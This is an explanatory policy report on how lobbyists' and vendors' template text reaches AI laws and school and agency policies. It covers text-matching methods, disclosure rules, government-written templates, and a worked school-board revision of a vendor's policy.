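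The developers found that scores above 100 gave a reasonable set of matches. A passage needs at least 50 matching words to reach that score. The 18-word clause above, with "a substantial" in place of "the controlling", would score only 30. LID is therefore good at finding copied paragraphs, but a drafter could copy the most important definition in a bill without coming near the cutoff. The developers advised worried users to check lower scores too, and acknowledged that LID counts synonyms as mismatches and misses bills rewritten to avoid detection.

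Linder and colleagues tested whether high scores identify related bills. They took 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had sorted into tables by subject and checked whether high-scoring pairs came from the same table. Pairs that scored above 100 usually did, but the method found only a tiny share of all the pairs from the same table. This is less of a problem for detecting copies, because two bills on the same subject may have been drafted independently and have no wording in common.

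Legislative boilerplate also causes false alarms. For example, a New Jersey bill on health insurers includes the words "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly", part of a formula that could match ten or more words of an unrelated bill from another state. To correct for this, Linder and colleagues lowered the score of any passage whose vocabulary is common across many other matches.

All these methods need a copy of the model, but LobbyBack, a system described in *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar), works without one. It finds groups of bills with shared wording and reconstructs what the original might have looked like. *Researchers unmaks lobbyists' model legislation* (Newman, 2016) reports that the team then compared its groups with more than 1,800 known model texts and found 360 that matched. A tool like this might have picked out the bills that resembled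 Workday's draft before any reporter obtained it, but it couldn't have identified Workday as the source.

### LobbyPlag and the European privacy law

A well-known public use of text comparison dates from 2013, when the European Parliament was considering the General Data Protection Regulation. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noticed that some members of the Parliament had proposed amendments with the same wording as papers from Amazon, eBay and industry associations. He took his evidence to the journalist Richard Gutjahr and a group of data journalists and developers, who built a website called LobbyPlag. According to Open Knowledge Foundation's *Lobbyplag* (2013), the site put lobbyists' texts next to the amendments so that readers could compare them.

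Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported that 19 MEPs had proposed amendments copied from industry. Malcolm Harbour, a British Conservative, had proposed 14 such amendments. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation* reported that 25.45% of his amendments contained lobby text, which implies that he proposed about 55 in total.

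EDRi's *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013) lists consequential examples of copied text in the opinion of the Parliament's internal market committee. The committee adopted a looser definition of "pseudonymous" data, which would have left more personal data with weak protection. It also deleted the requirement that a company's data protection officer be independent, a change the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation had wanted. These were one committee's recommendations, so the copying proves that industry wording reached lawmakers, but not that it reached the final law.

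Harbour replied that he had "consulted extensively". The Independent reported a stronger point from his allies, that MEPs on the privacy side had copied text too. LobbyPlag later covered 3,100 amendments and found text from privacy groups, according to Civic Tech Field Guide. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green MEP, answered that the two sides weren't equal, because companies sent hundreds of submissions and privacy groups sent far fewer.

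LobbyPlag had advantages that few American investigators have. The lobby papers were available and named their authors, and each amendment was attributed to a named MEP. The papers also proposed changes to a draft law that the European Commission had already published, which made it easier to work out who had written first. Even so, Marco Maas, who set up the site, said that one German MEP had "no idea" where his wording had come from. Two others promised to disclose their sources in future. The site is now inactive.

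### What matching text leaves open

A match doesn't show who copied whom. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the three 2023 bills resembling Workday's draft may have drawn on it or contributed to it. Their method also leaves open the possibility that a bill introduced in 2023 contains wording its sponsor added in 2024.

The same problem applies to the other two models. The Lawyers' Committee published its model in December 2023, but four similar bills date from that year, so the committee may have drawn on some of them. ALEC finalized its model in August 2024, after most legislatures had finished their sessions for the year. One of the four bills that resemble it came from Utah, which had set up its own AI office that year, so ALEC may have copied Utah's bill.

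It is easy to mistake which text was copied from which. Newman's article presents ALEC as the author of the "stand your ground" laws without mentioning that Florida's law came before ALEC's model. Comparing the state laws with each other as well as with the model, as Jansa and Garrett did, guards against this mistake.

Two texts can also match because both drew on a third, as may have happened with the clause on professionals that Colorado's chatbot bill shares with the People-First Chatbot Bill. Trade associations make the original source harder to identify. EDRi pointed out that large technology companies lobbied on the privacy law in their own names, through their associations, and through a coalition of those associations. When an amendment matches the American Chamber of Commerce's paper, readers can't tell from the text which member wrote the sentence.

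A match does not mean that the template's author supports the bill. Workday withdrew its full endorsement of California's AB 2930 after lawmakers changed the bill, but Pham and colleagues still found a match when they compared the latest version with Workday's draft.

Agreement between a company and a lawmaker is weak evidence of influence for a similar reason. The lawmaker may already have held the view, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the same caution from research on federal agencies: a rule that suits an industry doesn't by itself prove that the industry captured the agency.

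Text-matching software can't detect a clause that both documents omit. Neither Workday's draft nor AB 2930 included a private right of action. That omission may have benefited vendors more than any sentence in the bill, but it added nothing to the similarity score. A person has to notice such an omission, usually by comparing the bill with a stricter one.

### Records that identify an author

The missing information is usually in documents that someone has to request, leak or find. Public records requests work best against agencies. Eagly and Schwartz used them to obtain Lexipol's contracts, and EFF used them to obtain Axon's emails with police. Tran and colleagues filed requests with federal agencies for 146 public comments on AI that the agencies hadn't published. Requests are less useful against lawmakers because the federal records law doesn't cover Congress and some state legislatures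 exempt much of their own correspondence.

Leaks fill part of that gap, as they did for Workday's draft and for the ALEC proposals that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin studied. A leaked draft provides the text to compare, but it may not show when the author wrote it or which legislators received it.

File metadata can sometimes show when a draft was created and who wrote it, because word processors often save the creation time, the author's name and the organization that licensed the software. If a senator's office released a bill draft whose properties named a vendor's lawyer, that would be much stronger evidence of vendor authorship than a similarity score. But converting a file to PDF can replace the original details, a copied template may still name someone who worked on an earlier document, and anyone can erase the information before sending the file. For Workday's draft, a reliable creation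 date would help settle whether the company or California's legislature used "controlling factor" first.

Lobbying registers show who was lobbying, but rarely what they asked for. *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that organizations provide most of the information in the European Union's register voluntarily, with little oversight, and that it is hard to tell which laws or MEPs they are trying to influence. Since 2019, MEPs in certain key positions have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. These records are more useful because each meeting has a date.

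Membership lists and declarations of interests can reveal links that the texts themselves don't show. Corporate Europe Observatory found that nine of the 19 MEPs who had proposed copied amendments belonged to the European Internet Foundation, a forum that brings politicians together with technology companies. It also reported that Harbour had left a directorship at a technology policy group off his declaration of interests. These links help explain how a text might have reached an MEP, though an MEP can belong to a forum and still write his own amendments.

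Hearings are the most transparent source because witnesses state their requests on the record. The public knows from a hearing that Google asked for changes to Hawaii's chatbot bill. But witnesses may not disclose every client, as Colorado legislators found with the lawyer who testified for ALEC's asbestos bill.

In Workday's case, the text comparison identified Oklahoma but missed Connecticut, where the sponsor said he had considered the company's model. Connecticut is the stronger example of influence despite its lower score, because the only public evidence for Oklahoma is the wording. The next step for Oklahoma would be to ask the sponsor where the text came from.

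### What language models add

Newer software compares meaning instead of exact words, which could catch the paraphrase that sentence scoring missed. A language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) uses embeddings to find administrative decisions that officials wrote from the same template. It avoids scores based on insertions and deletions because those give too much weight to surface wording.

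Suresh and colleagues applied this idea to lobbying. They collected position papers from European interest groups, had language models summarize them, and compared the meaning of the summaries with that of MEPs' speeches and amendments. A speech that calls for a higher tax can resemble a paper that calls for a lower one, so the team also tested a second model that rejects contradictory pairs.

No official list shows which MEPs agree with which lobby groups, so Suresh and colleagues checked their results against Twitter. At a setting that flagged 5% of pairs with no retweet between them, the method found 32.5% of the pairs in which one side had retweeted the other, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team had Twitter accounts for 666 MEPs and 1,676 groups, and only 8,754 of the roughly 1.1 million possible pairs had a retweet between them. At those rates, the method would flag about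 2,800 pairs with a retweet and 55,000 without, so only about one flagged pair in 20 would have a known link. Some of the others surely share views without retweeting each other, but the results are still only leads to investigate. The team published only group averages to avoid harming the reputations of individual MEPs.

Unlike ordinary scoring, their language models correctly interpreted small changes with large legal effects, such as replacing "shall" with "should". They did worse when an amendment deleted or added a whole article, because they tended to invent an explanation. The team dropped those amendments and kept 88,853 of about 105,000.

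Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract evidence from 2,664 public comments on AI submitted to federal agencies. They report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of items the model found with the share of its answers that were right, with 1 being perfect. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 at finding citations, but only 0.70 at identifying commenters' organizations, the information that investigators of hidden authorship need most. It missed about a third of those organizations.

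A more cautious use of a model worked much better. For each citation that simple rules couldn't classify, the team had Claude Opus 5 search the web and rate its confidence in its answer. They kept the high-confidence half and classified the rest by hand. Of the 623 kept answers they checked, 620 were right.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that answers from commercial language models vary with the prompt and the model. The paper's own tool scores how strongly a policy emphasizes goals such as safety or competition. It doesn't look for copying, but the warning also applies to asking a chatbot whether a vendor wrote a bill, so a useful answer has to point to passages that a person can compare.

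### School and agency policies

Researchers have begun to use language models on school documents, though not to search for vendors' text. Memon and colleagues had two people code the topics in state AI guidance, then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the coding. The model flagged 145 of 1,080 entries. The researchers reviewed each one and agreed with the model on 60, so it caught real errors, but most of its flags were wrong. Another model helped draft the list of sources and code the affiliations of the people credited in each document, including any from companies, and a researcher reviewed all of that work. This approach can identify a vendor only if the state names it.

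No published study appears to have compared the AI policies of school districts or police departments with vendors' templates on a large scale, with or without language models. One obstacle is collecting the texts. Pham and colleagues could download bills from a single public database and still had trouble with inconsistent file formats. The country has thousands of school districts and police departments, and each posts its own documents or posts none.

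A resident can check a single policy for copied text without special software by searching the web for its most unusual phrases. Data Science for Social Good considered web searches a poor way to trace bills, because a search engine accepts only short phrases and returns many irrelevant pages, but a school policy may be only five pages long, and searching for its phrases takes an hour or so. The search finds only templates that someone has put online. If a vendor emailed its draft to the superintendent, the resident can request the email, which is a public record in most states.

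## Ways to balance vendor influence

A resident who requests a superintendent's emails will usually learn who wrote a policy only after the board has adopted it. Other remedies can work earlier. Lawmakers can require bills to name their drafters, governments can write their own templates, and boards can change how they review outside drafts. There is little evidence on whether any of these remedies changes the final rules, and each has drawbacks.

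### Naming the drafter

Since 1975, Oregon has required bills to name any private organization that formally requested them. Giving a legislator a finished draft counts as a formal request (*OR Rev Stat § 171.127*, 2015, via Justia). The chief sponsor signs a statement that the list of names is complete. If an Oregon legislator had introduced Workday's draft at the company's request, the bill would have had to name Workday.

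The names go on the bill when the sponsor files it, so the rule would miss text added later by amendment, which is how Tennessee's car dealers got their language into a bill about rickshaws. It also wouldn't cover a company that asks for changes to a pending bill, as Google did in Hawaii. Enforcement is also light. According to the Oregon Legislature's *At the request of… Criteria*, the chief clerk's office accepts names as the sponsor submits them and tries to fix only obvious typos.

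Kansas adopted a similar rule after years of argument. Its lawmakers can keep their names off a bill by introducing it through a committee. KMUW's *Kansas Legislator Proposes Measure Ending Anonymous Bills* (2018) reports that a newspaper found more than 94% of the bills passed in the previous session had no named sponsor. In 2017, the House had rejected a proposal to bar anonymous bills. Blaine Finch, a Republican who opposed it, argued that a bill's merit is in its idea "and not necessarily the person who brings it", according to Kansas Public Radio's *Kansas House Rejects Proposal Barring Anonymous Bills* (2017).

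Since January 2024, the Kansas House has printed on each bill the name of whoever requested it, including lobbyists. This let readers see that a lobbyist for Evergy, the state's largest electricity company, had requested a bill to rewrite how the state sets electric rates, Newsday reported. The Kansas Senate doesn't have to follow the rule. The Council of State Governments knew of no other chamber that lists lobbyists on its bills, according to KVIA, though Oregon apparently does too.

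New Hampshire legislators have considered at least three disclosure bills. The 2017 version covered only text that a group or business had officially voted to adopt and had distributed in more than one state, according to a flyer from Granite State Progress (2017), an advocacy group that supported it. That definition fits ALEC's models well, but Workday could have said it never voted on its draft. Legislators sent a 2019 version to interim study (Citizens Count's *HB 441 (2019)*), and the House killed another in 2022 (Citizens Count's *HB 1084 (2022)*). The Missouri House's *HB 1150* would have let outsiders who could document a model's source ask a committee chair to add it to the bill's fiscal note. People who run text comparisons could have used that rule, but it would have helped little with a confidential draft.

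One likely reason such rules are rare is that legislators would have to vote to expose their own sources. Others object on principle. When Chris Taylor, a Wisconsin Democrat, proposed making ALEC register as a lobbyist, Rick Esenberg of the Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty argued that people who speak publicly about legislation shouldn't face regulatory requirements for doing so. That is a reasonable objection to registration, but it is weaker against a rule like Oregon's, which places the duty on the legislator who files the bill and doesn't restrict the outside group's speech.

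Strict disclosure rules might also lead companies to hide their role in drafting. If a rule covers only complete drafts, a lobbyist can suggest clauses one at a time by phone, or a trade association can send the text under its own name. The Chamber of Progress has described Google working with lawmakers provision by provision, a method that a rule like Oregon's would not cover. However, company lobbyists in Kansas still requested bills after the House began printing their names.

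Open drafting files are harder to avoid, because they can include the emails and notes that lawmakers exchange with outsiders while preparing a bill. More than half of the states keep these files confidential, a specialist at the National Conference of State Legislatures told the Center for Public Integrity. Wisconsin makes them public. One file there showed that business groups had helped draft a 2014 bill that made it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers. Governor Scott Walker had called a change to the state university's mission statement a mistake, but another file showed that his aides had requested it. However, public access may make legislators less candid with their own attorneys.

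No study appears to have measured whether disclosure changes how lawmakers vote or what bills contain. Kansas would be a good place to study this because a researcher could compare its House with its Senate. These disclosure rules don't apply to school boards or police departments, but either could name the source at the top of each draft policy, as Wisconsin's education department did with the guidance it borrowed from Washington State.

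### Templates that governments write

Governments can also reduce their reliance on vendors' templates by sharing their own. The largest such effort on AI is the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in November 2023 with about 50 agencies. The coalition published its first templates on March 13, 2024, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Its documents now include an AI policy, a governance handbook, an incident response plan and a vendor agreement, and any agency can copy them for free.

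By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, San José Spotlight reported. The public list in City of San José's *Join the Coalition* names more than 600 of these agencies, including large cities, a few school districts, a cemetery district and a mosquito control district. An agency can join without adopting the coalition's policy, and a member might do no more than attend meetings.

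More is known about the coalition's AI FactSheet, a form on which agencies ask vendors 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. More than 300 public bodies use it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers with AI expertise scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale, and the team interviewed 19 people from vendors and agencies.

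Vendors described the purpose of their products much better than how they had built or tested them. On training data, 22 of the 39 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public dataset, so an agency couldn't compare two products on the same test.

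Part of the explanation is that the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Small companies saw the registry as free advertising, but they also knew competitors would read it. One told the researchers that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anything a company sends an agency can become public through a records request. Another reason is that many companies build on a larger developer's model and can't see its training data.

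Vendors often know their products best, which is a common defense of vendor-written rules. But the FactSheets show that vendors don't necessarily share what they know when a buyer asks, and that they don't know the answers to some important questions.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. An agency can ask what a vague answer means, then run a pilot or commission an independent test. One official described a vendor that gave fuller answers because it trusted that the questions weren't a "gotcha". The researchers volunteered with the coalition during the study, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. They measured what vendors disclosed but didn't test whether agencies that used the form bought better systems.

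Making fact sheets compulsory might help. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that states require them before awarding or renewing a contract. Virginia agencies complete the state's own form, the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, while choosing a vendor. It covers bias testing and training data. A vendor that wants the contract has a stronger reason to answer, but a requirement can't supply information that only the developer of the underlying model has.

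The same Federation of American Scientists analysis classified 77% of the provisions in state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah as standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These shares suggest that most public buyers start from general purchasing language, a gap the coalition's vendor agreement is meant to fill. A low share of such provisions doesn't prove that a contract is weak, since one enforceable audit clause may be more useful than ten vague ones.

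### Vendors inside the coalition

More than 50 vendors take part in the GovAI Coalition. They can join most activities except those that may involve procurement, a rule that the city says protects vendors from disqualification in later bidding. Only government officials can sit on the board.

The city is now turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reports that the council unanimously approved the change in April 2026 and that the board will still consist of government officials. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the transition. Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* reports that the coalition then plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsorships.

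The coalition's annual summit already has sponsors, and GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2025* lists Amazon Web Services as one. This year's summit, which opens on December 9, includes a session on assessing vendors' offerings and negotiating contracts. Government Technology's *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026* lists Oakland's chief information officer as the session's moderator and a Salesforce employee as its only other speaker. The last day is for government staff only.

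None of this shows that a vendor has changed the templates. But if sponsors start providing much of the budget, the coalition will look more like TeachAI, whose donors also sat on its committees. Publishing the sponsors' names and the amounts they pay would be an easy safeguard.

A public agency can also favor a type of product without any vendor's involvement. The California Department of Education's *Model Policy* for schools, which a 2024 state law required, sets out 26 principles. Several are stricter than the school templates that vendors publish. For example, contracts should include audit rights and deletion of student data, and guardians should give consent every year before schools use AI tools that interact with students on their own. But another principle is that all approved software should include monitoring that can detect risks to student well-being. A district that follows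 it would have to reject a simple, private tool that keeps no record of what students type.

### Templates from unions and advocates

Unions and advocacy groups offer texts that vendors would be unlikely to write. The Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* lists criteria for judging bills on hiring and monitoring software. The criteria include bias testing, disclosure to workers, and human review of any decision on request. They also include a right for unions to evaluate such software independently and a ban on using it to identify or penalize union organizers.

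Those last two clauses serve the union as an organization, but they may also be good policy, since a company is unlikely to publish evidence that its own software screens out union supporters. A legislator who notices that these are separate choices can still adopt the rule on human review without giving unions a formal role.

Advocates' claims need checking as well. The guide warns that legislators have introduced "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, citing a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which also supplied the principles behind the criteria. Pham and colleagues found nine bills similar to Workday's draft, and The Record had found six. The guide names the states but not the bills. It includes Colorado but also recommends that state's 2024 law as pro-worker, so a reader can't tell which Colorado bill it means.

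The Massachusetts Teachers Association gives its local unions a letter they can send to ask a district which AI programs it uses. The letter cites the state's collective bargaining law and requests the name and version of each program, the data it collects, and the job titles of employees who do related work. New York City had no list of the AI products in its schools as late as summer 2026, so a letter like this could produce a district's first inventory.

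The request about job titles reflects the union's interest in protecting jobs. A handout by the Somerville Educators' Union in the same toolkit lists the loss of union work among AI's dangers, alongside threats to students' privacy and critical thinking. A parent may share the privacy concern without thinking that schools should reject an AI tool because it would replace some staff time.

Rival templates reach legislators, as the AI Civil Rights Act and the state versions of the People-First Chatbot Bill show. Researchers don't know whether a rival template makes the final law better, because they have counted similar bills but have not compared outcomes in legislatures that had one template with outcomes in those that had several.

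### Staff and expert help

A public body with enough skilled staff can use anyone's template safely, including a vendor's. Most legislatures have a nonpartisan office that drafts bills. A guide from the Oregon Legislature explains why amateurs get into trouble: state law, for example, contains dozens of different definitions of "public body". Such an office can catch a wrong citation like the one Missouri copied from ALEC. But its lawyers follow a legislator's instructions. If she asks them to use a vendor's definition, they will probably make it fit the state code without asking whether it covers enough products.

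Going by the estimate from Hansen and colleagues, a legislature of 150 members would have to spend another $15 million a year on staff to reduce its overlap with earlier laws by about four points, and less copying doesn't necessarily make better law. Staff also do many other things, so reducing vendors' influence is at most part of the case for hiring them.

States can save money by sharing experts. More than 200 lawmakers from 48 states joined the Multistate AI Working Group, which began in 2023. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy hosts its successor, the State AI Policy Forum (Miller, 2025, *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs*). A forum like this lets a legislator with one aide hear from a computer scientist before hearing from a lobbyist. But it also gives lobbyists one place to reach many states, as Workday did when it presented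 its ideas to James Maroney's group.

Who pays for such a forum therefore matters, and Miller doesn't name the funders. A university host provides some distance from vendors, but the lawmakers would still need to know about any corporate funding and who chooses the speakers.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National League of Cities worked with the GovAI Coalition on a guide to AI for elected officials. Government Technology lists it among the handouts at this year's summit. The guide may help council members ask better questions, but nobody has yet reported testing whether it does.

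### Rules for handling a draft

Procedural rules cost less than hiring staff, and even a small school board can adopt them. The simplest rule is to compare at least two templates before editing either. The Student-First AI Policy requires independent evidence that a product works, but a board that reads only eSpark's sample policy may not think to ask for it.

Comparing templates is less useful if their authors already work together, as several do through TeachAI, so a board should choose templates from authors whose interests conflict. No one appears to have tested whether boards that compare templates end up with different policies.

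Conflict-of-interest declarations are common in public bodies. The Los Angeles school board's president did not vote on screen time because he owned Google stock. These declarations are more likely to reveal investments than free training, conference travel or a superintendent's seat on a company's advisory panel, which could all affect which template reaches the board. Taylor's Wisconsin proposal would have covered some of this by requiring groups and legislators to report travel that the groups paid for.

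Public comment is the best-studied of these measures, though nearly all the research concerns federal agencies, which by law must consider the comments they receive. In work reviewed by Tran and colleagues, Susan Yackee and others found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text.

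These findings suggest that a comment period can increase vendors' influence if few others take part. A school board that posts a draft for two weeks may hear mainly from the companies that follow its agenda. Inviting particular people would probably help more than a general notice. Tran and colleagues found that universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of the same length. Earlier work they cite suggests that large campaigns of identical letters achieve little.

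Expiry dates make a public body reconsider a rule. ALEC's own model policies expire after a set period unless members renew them. California's model school policy recommends reviewing a district's AI strategy at least every two years, and Wisconsin recommends an annual review. Even a year between reviews can be too long. Google, for example, changed the age setting for Gemini in Classroom between March and August 2026.

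An expiry date can also remove protections for student data if the whole policy lapses because the board was too busy to renew it. It is safer to let approvals of particular products expire and keep the safeguards in force until the board replaces them. The vendor then has a reason to remind the board that a vote is due.

### A board reviews a vendor's one-page policy

Suppose a district with 2,000 students uses a company's reading program. The company adds a chatbot tutor to the program and sends the superintendent a one-page AI policy to adopt. The superintendent passes the policy to the school board, which has no lawyer on staff.

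Before discussing the clauses, the board records who sent the text, asks members and senior staff to declare any ties to the company, and prints California's model for comparison. It then checks the five places where a template can influence a decision. The vendor's clauses below are invented, but the revisions adapt ideas from California's policy and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Policy & Governance*.

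| Where the text can steer | Vendor's clause | Board's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "AI tool" means a standalone application whose main purpose is to generate text or images. | "AI tool" means any product, or feature of a product, that uses artificial intelligence as state law defines it. |
| Duty | The provider will handle student data responsibly and in line with the law. | The provider may not train or improve models with student data without the board's written consent. It must delete the data within 30 days after the contract ends and confirm this in writing. |
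| Exemption | Updates to approved products need no further review. | A new AI feature in an approved product stays off until district staff approve it. Spelling and grammar suggestions are exempt. |
| Enforcement | The district and the provider will work together to resolve any concerns. | The district may audit the provider, suspend the tool immediately, and end the contract without a fee if the provider breaks these rules. |
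| Missing option | No clause | Before students use a new AI tool, the board votes in public to approve it, try it for one term, wait, or do without it. Approval ends after two years unless the board renews it. |

The vendor's definition would exclude its own tutor, which is a feature of a reading program, but cover a competitor's standalone chatbot. The revision uses the definition of artificial intelligence in state law, so the board doesn't have to write a technical one. That definition is broad enough to cover a spell-checker, so the board needs a short exemption further down.

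The duty in the vendor's text adds almost nothing, because the company must already follow the law and nobody can measure "responsibly". A rule against training models with student data is much easier to apply, and Wisconsin offers similar wording that a district can copy into a contract.

The clause on updates benefits the company most. The board approved the reading program years ago, so the tutor would reach every classroom as an update. Under the revision, the tutor would stay off until someone at the district reviewed it. Wisconsin also recommends requiring vendors to tell districts when they add generative AI to an existing product. Without that notice, staff might first learn of the change from a student.

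Better wording can't make the enforcement clause bind the company, because a board's policy binds only its own schools. The rights to audit, suspend and leave have to be in the contract, and the company may refuse them. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can make negotiations drag on or fail. A district with 2,000 students has little bargaining power, so it may have to decide which right matters most. The right to end the contract is probably the best one to keep, because the district can use it without hiring an auditor.

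The argument for uniform rules is strongest for vendor contracts. A small school district can't negotiate its own terms with every supplier, and a company is more likely to accept a contract that hundreds of districts use. Wisconsin points its districts to the National Data Privacy Agreement, a shared contract from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, which gives them uniform terms that don't come from the vendor. However, the Federation of American Scientists notes that when many governments adopt a contract that one state negotiated, they save time but are all locked into the same terms, including any bad ones.

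The last revision lets the board try an unproven AI tutor in a few classrooms for a term or wait until another district reports results, options that the vendor's page left out. California's policy recommends evaluating every AI tool for educational value before use, and the public vote gives parents a deadline for that evaluation.

All of this takes staff time. If the district uses 60 software products and each adds an AI feature twice a year, staff will have 120 features to review a year. At two hours each, that is 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. The board could reduce this work by dropping products that few teachers use or by sharing reviews with neighboring districts. Otherwise, staff will probably start approving features without reading about them, and the policy will have little effect.

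The company should still have a say. It may know that the tutor can't adjust to a student without storing her earlier answers, or that the 30-day deletion rule would erase records the district has to keep. The board can ask the company to comment on the revised text at the same public meeting as parents and teachers. It can then correct any real mistakes and leave the definition as it is.
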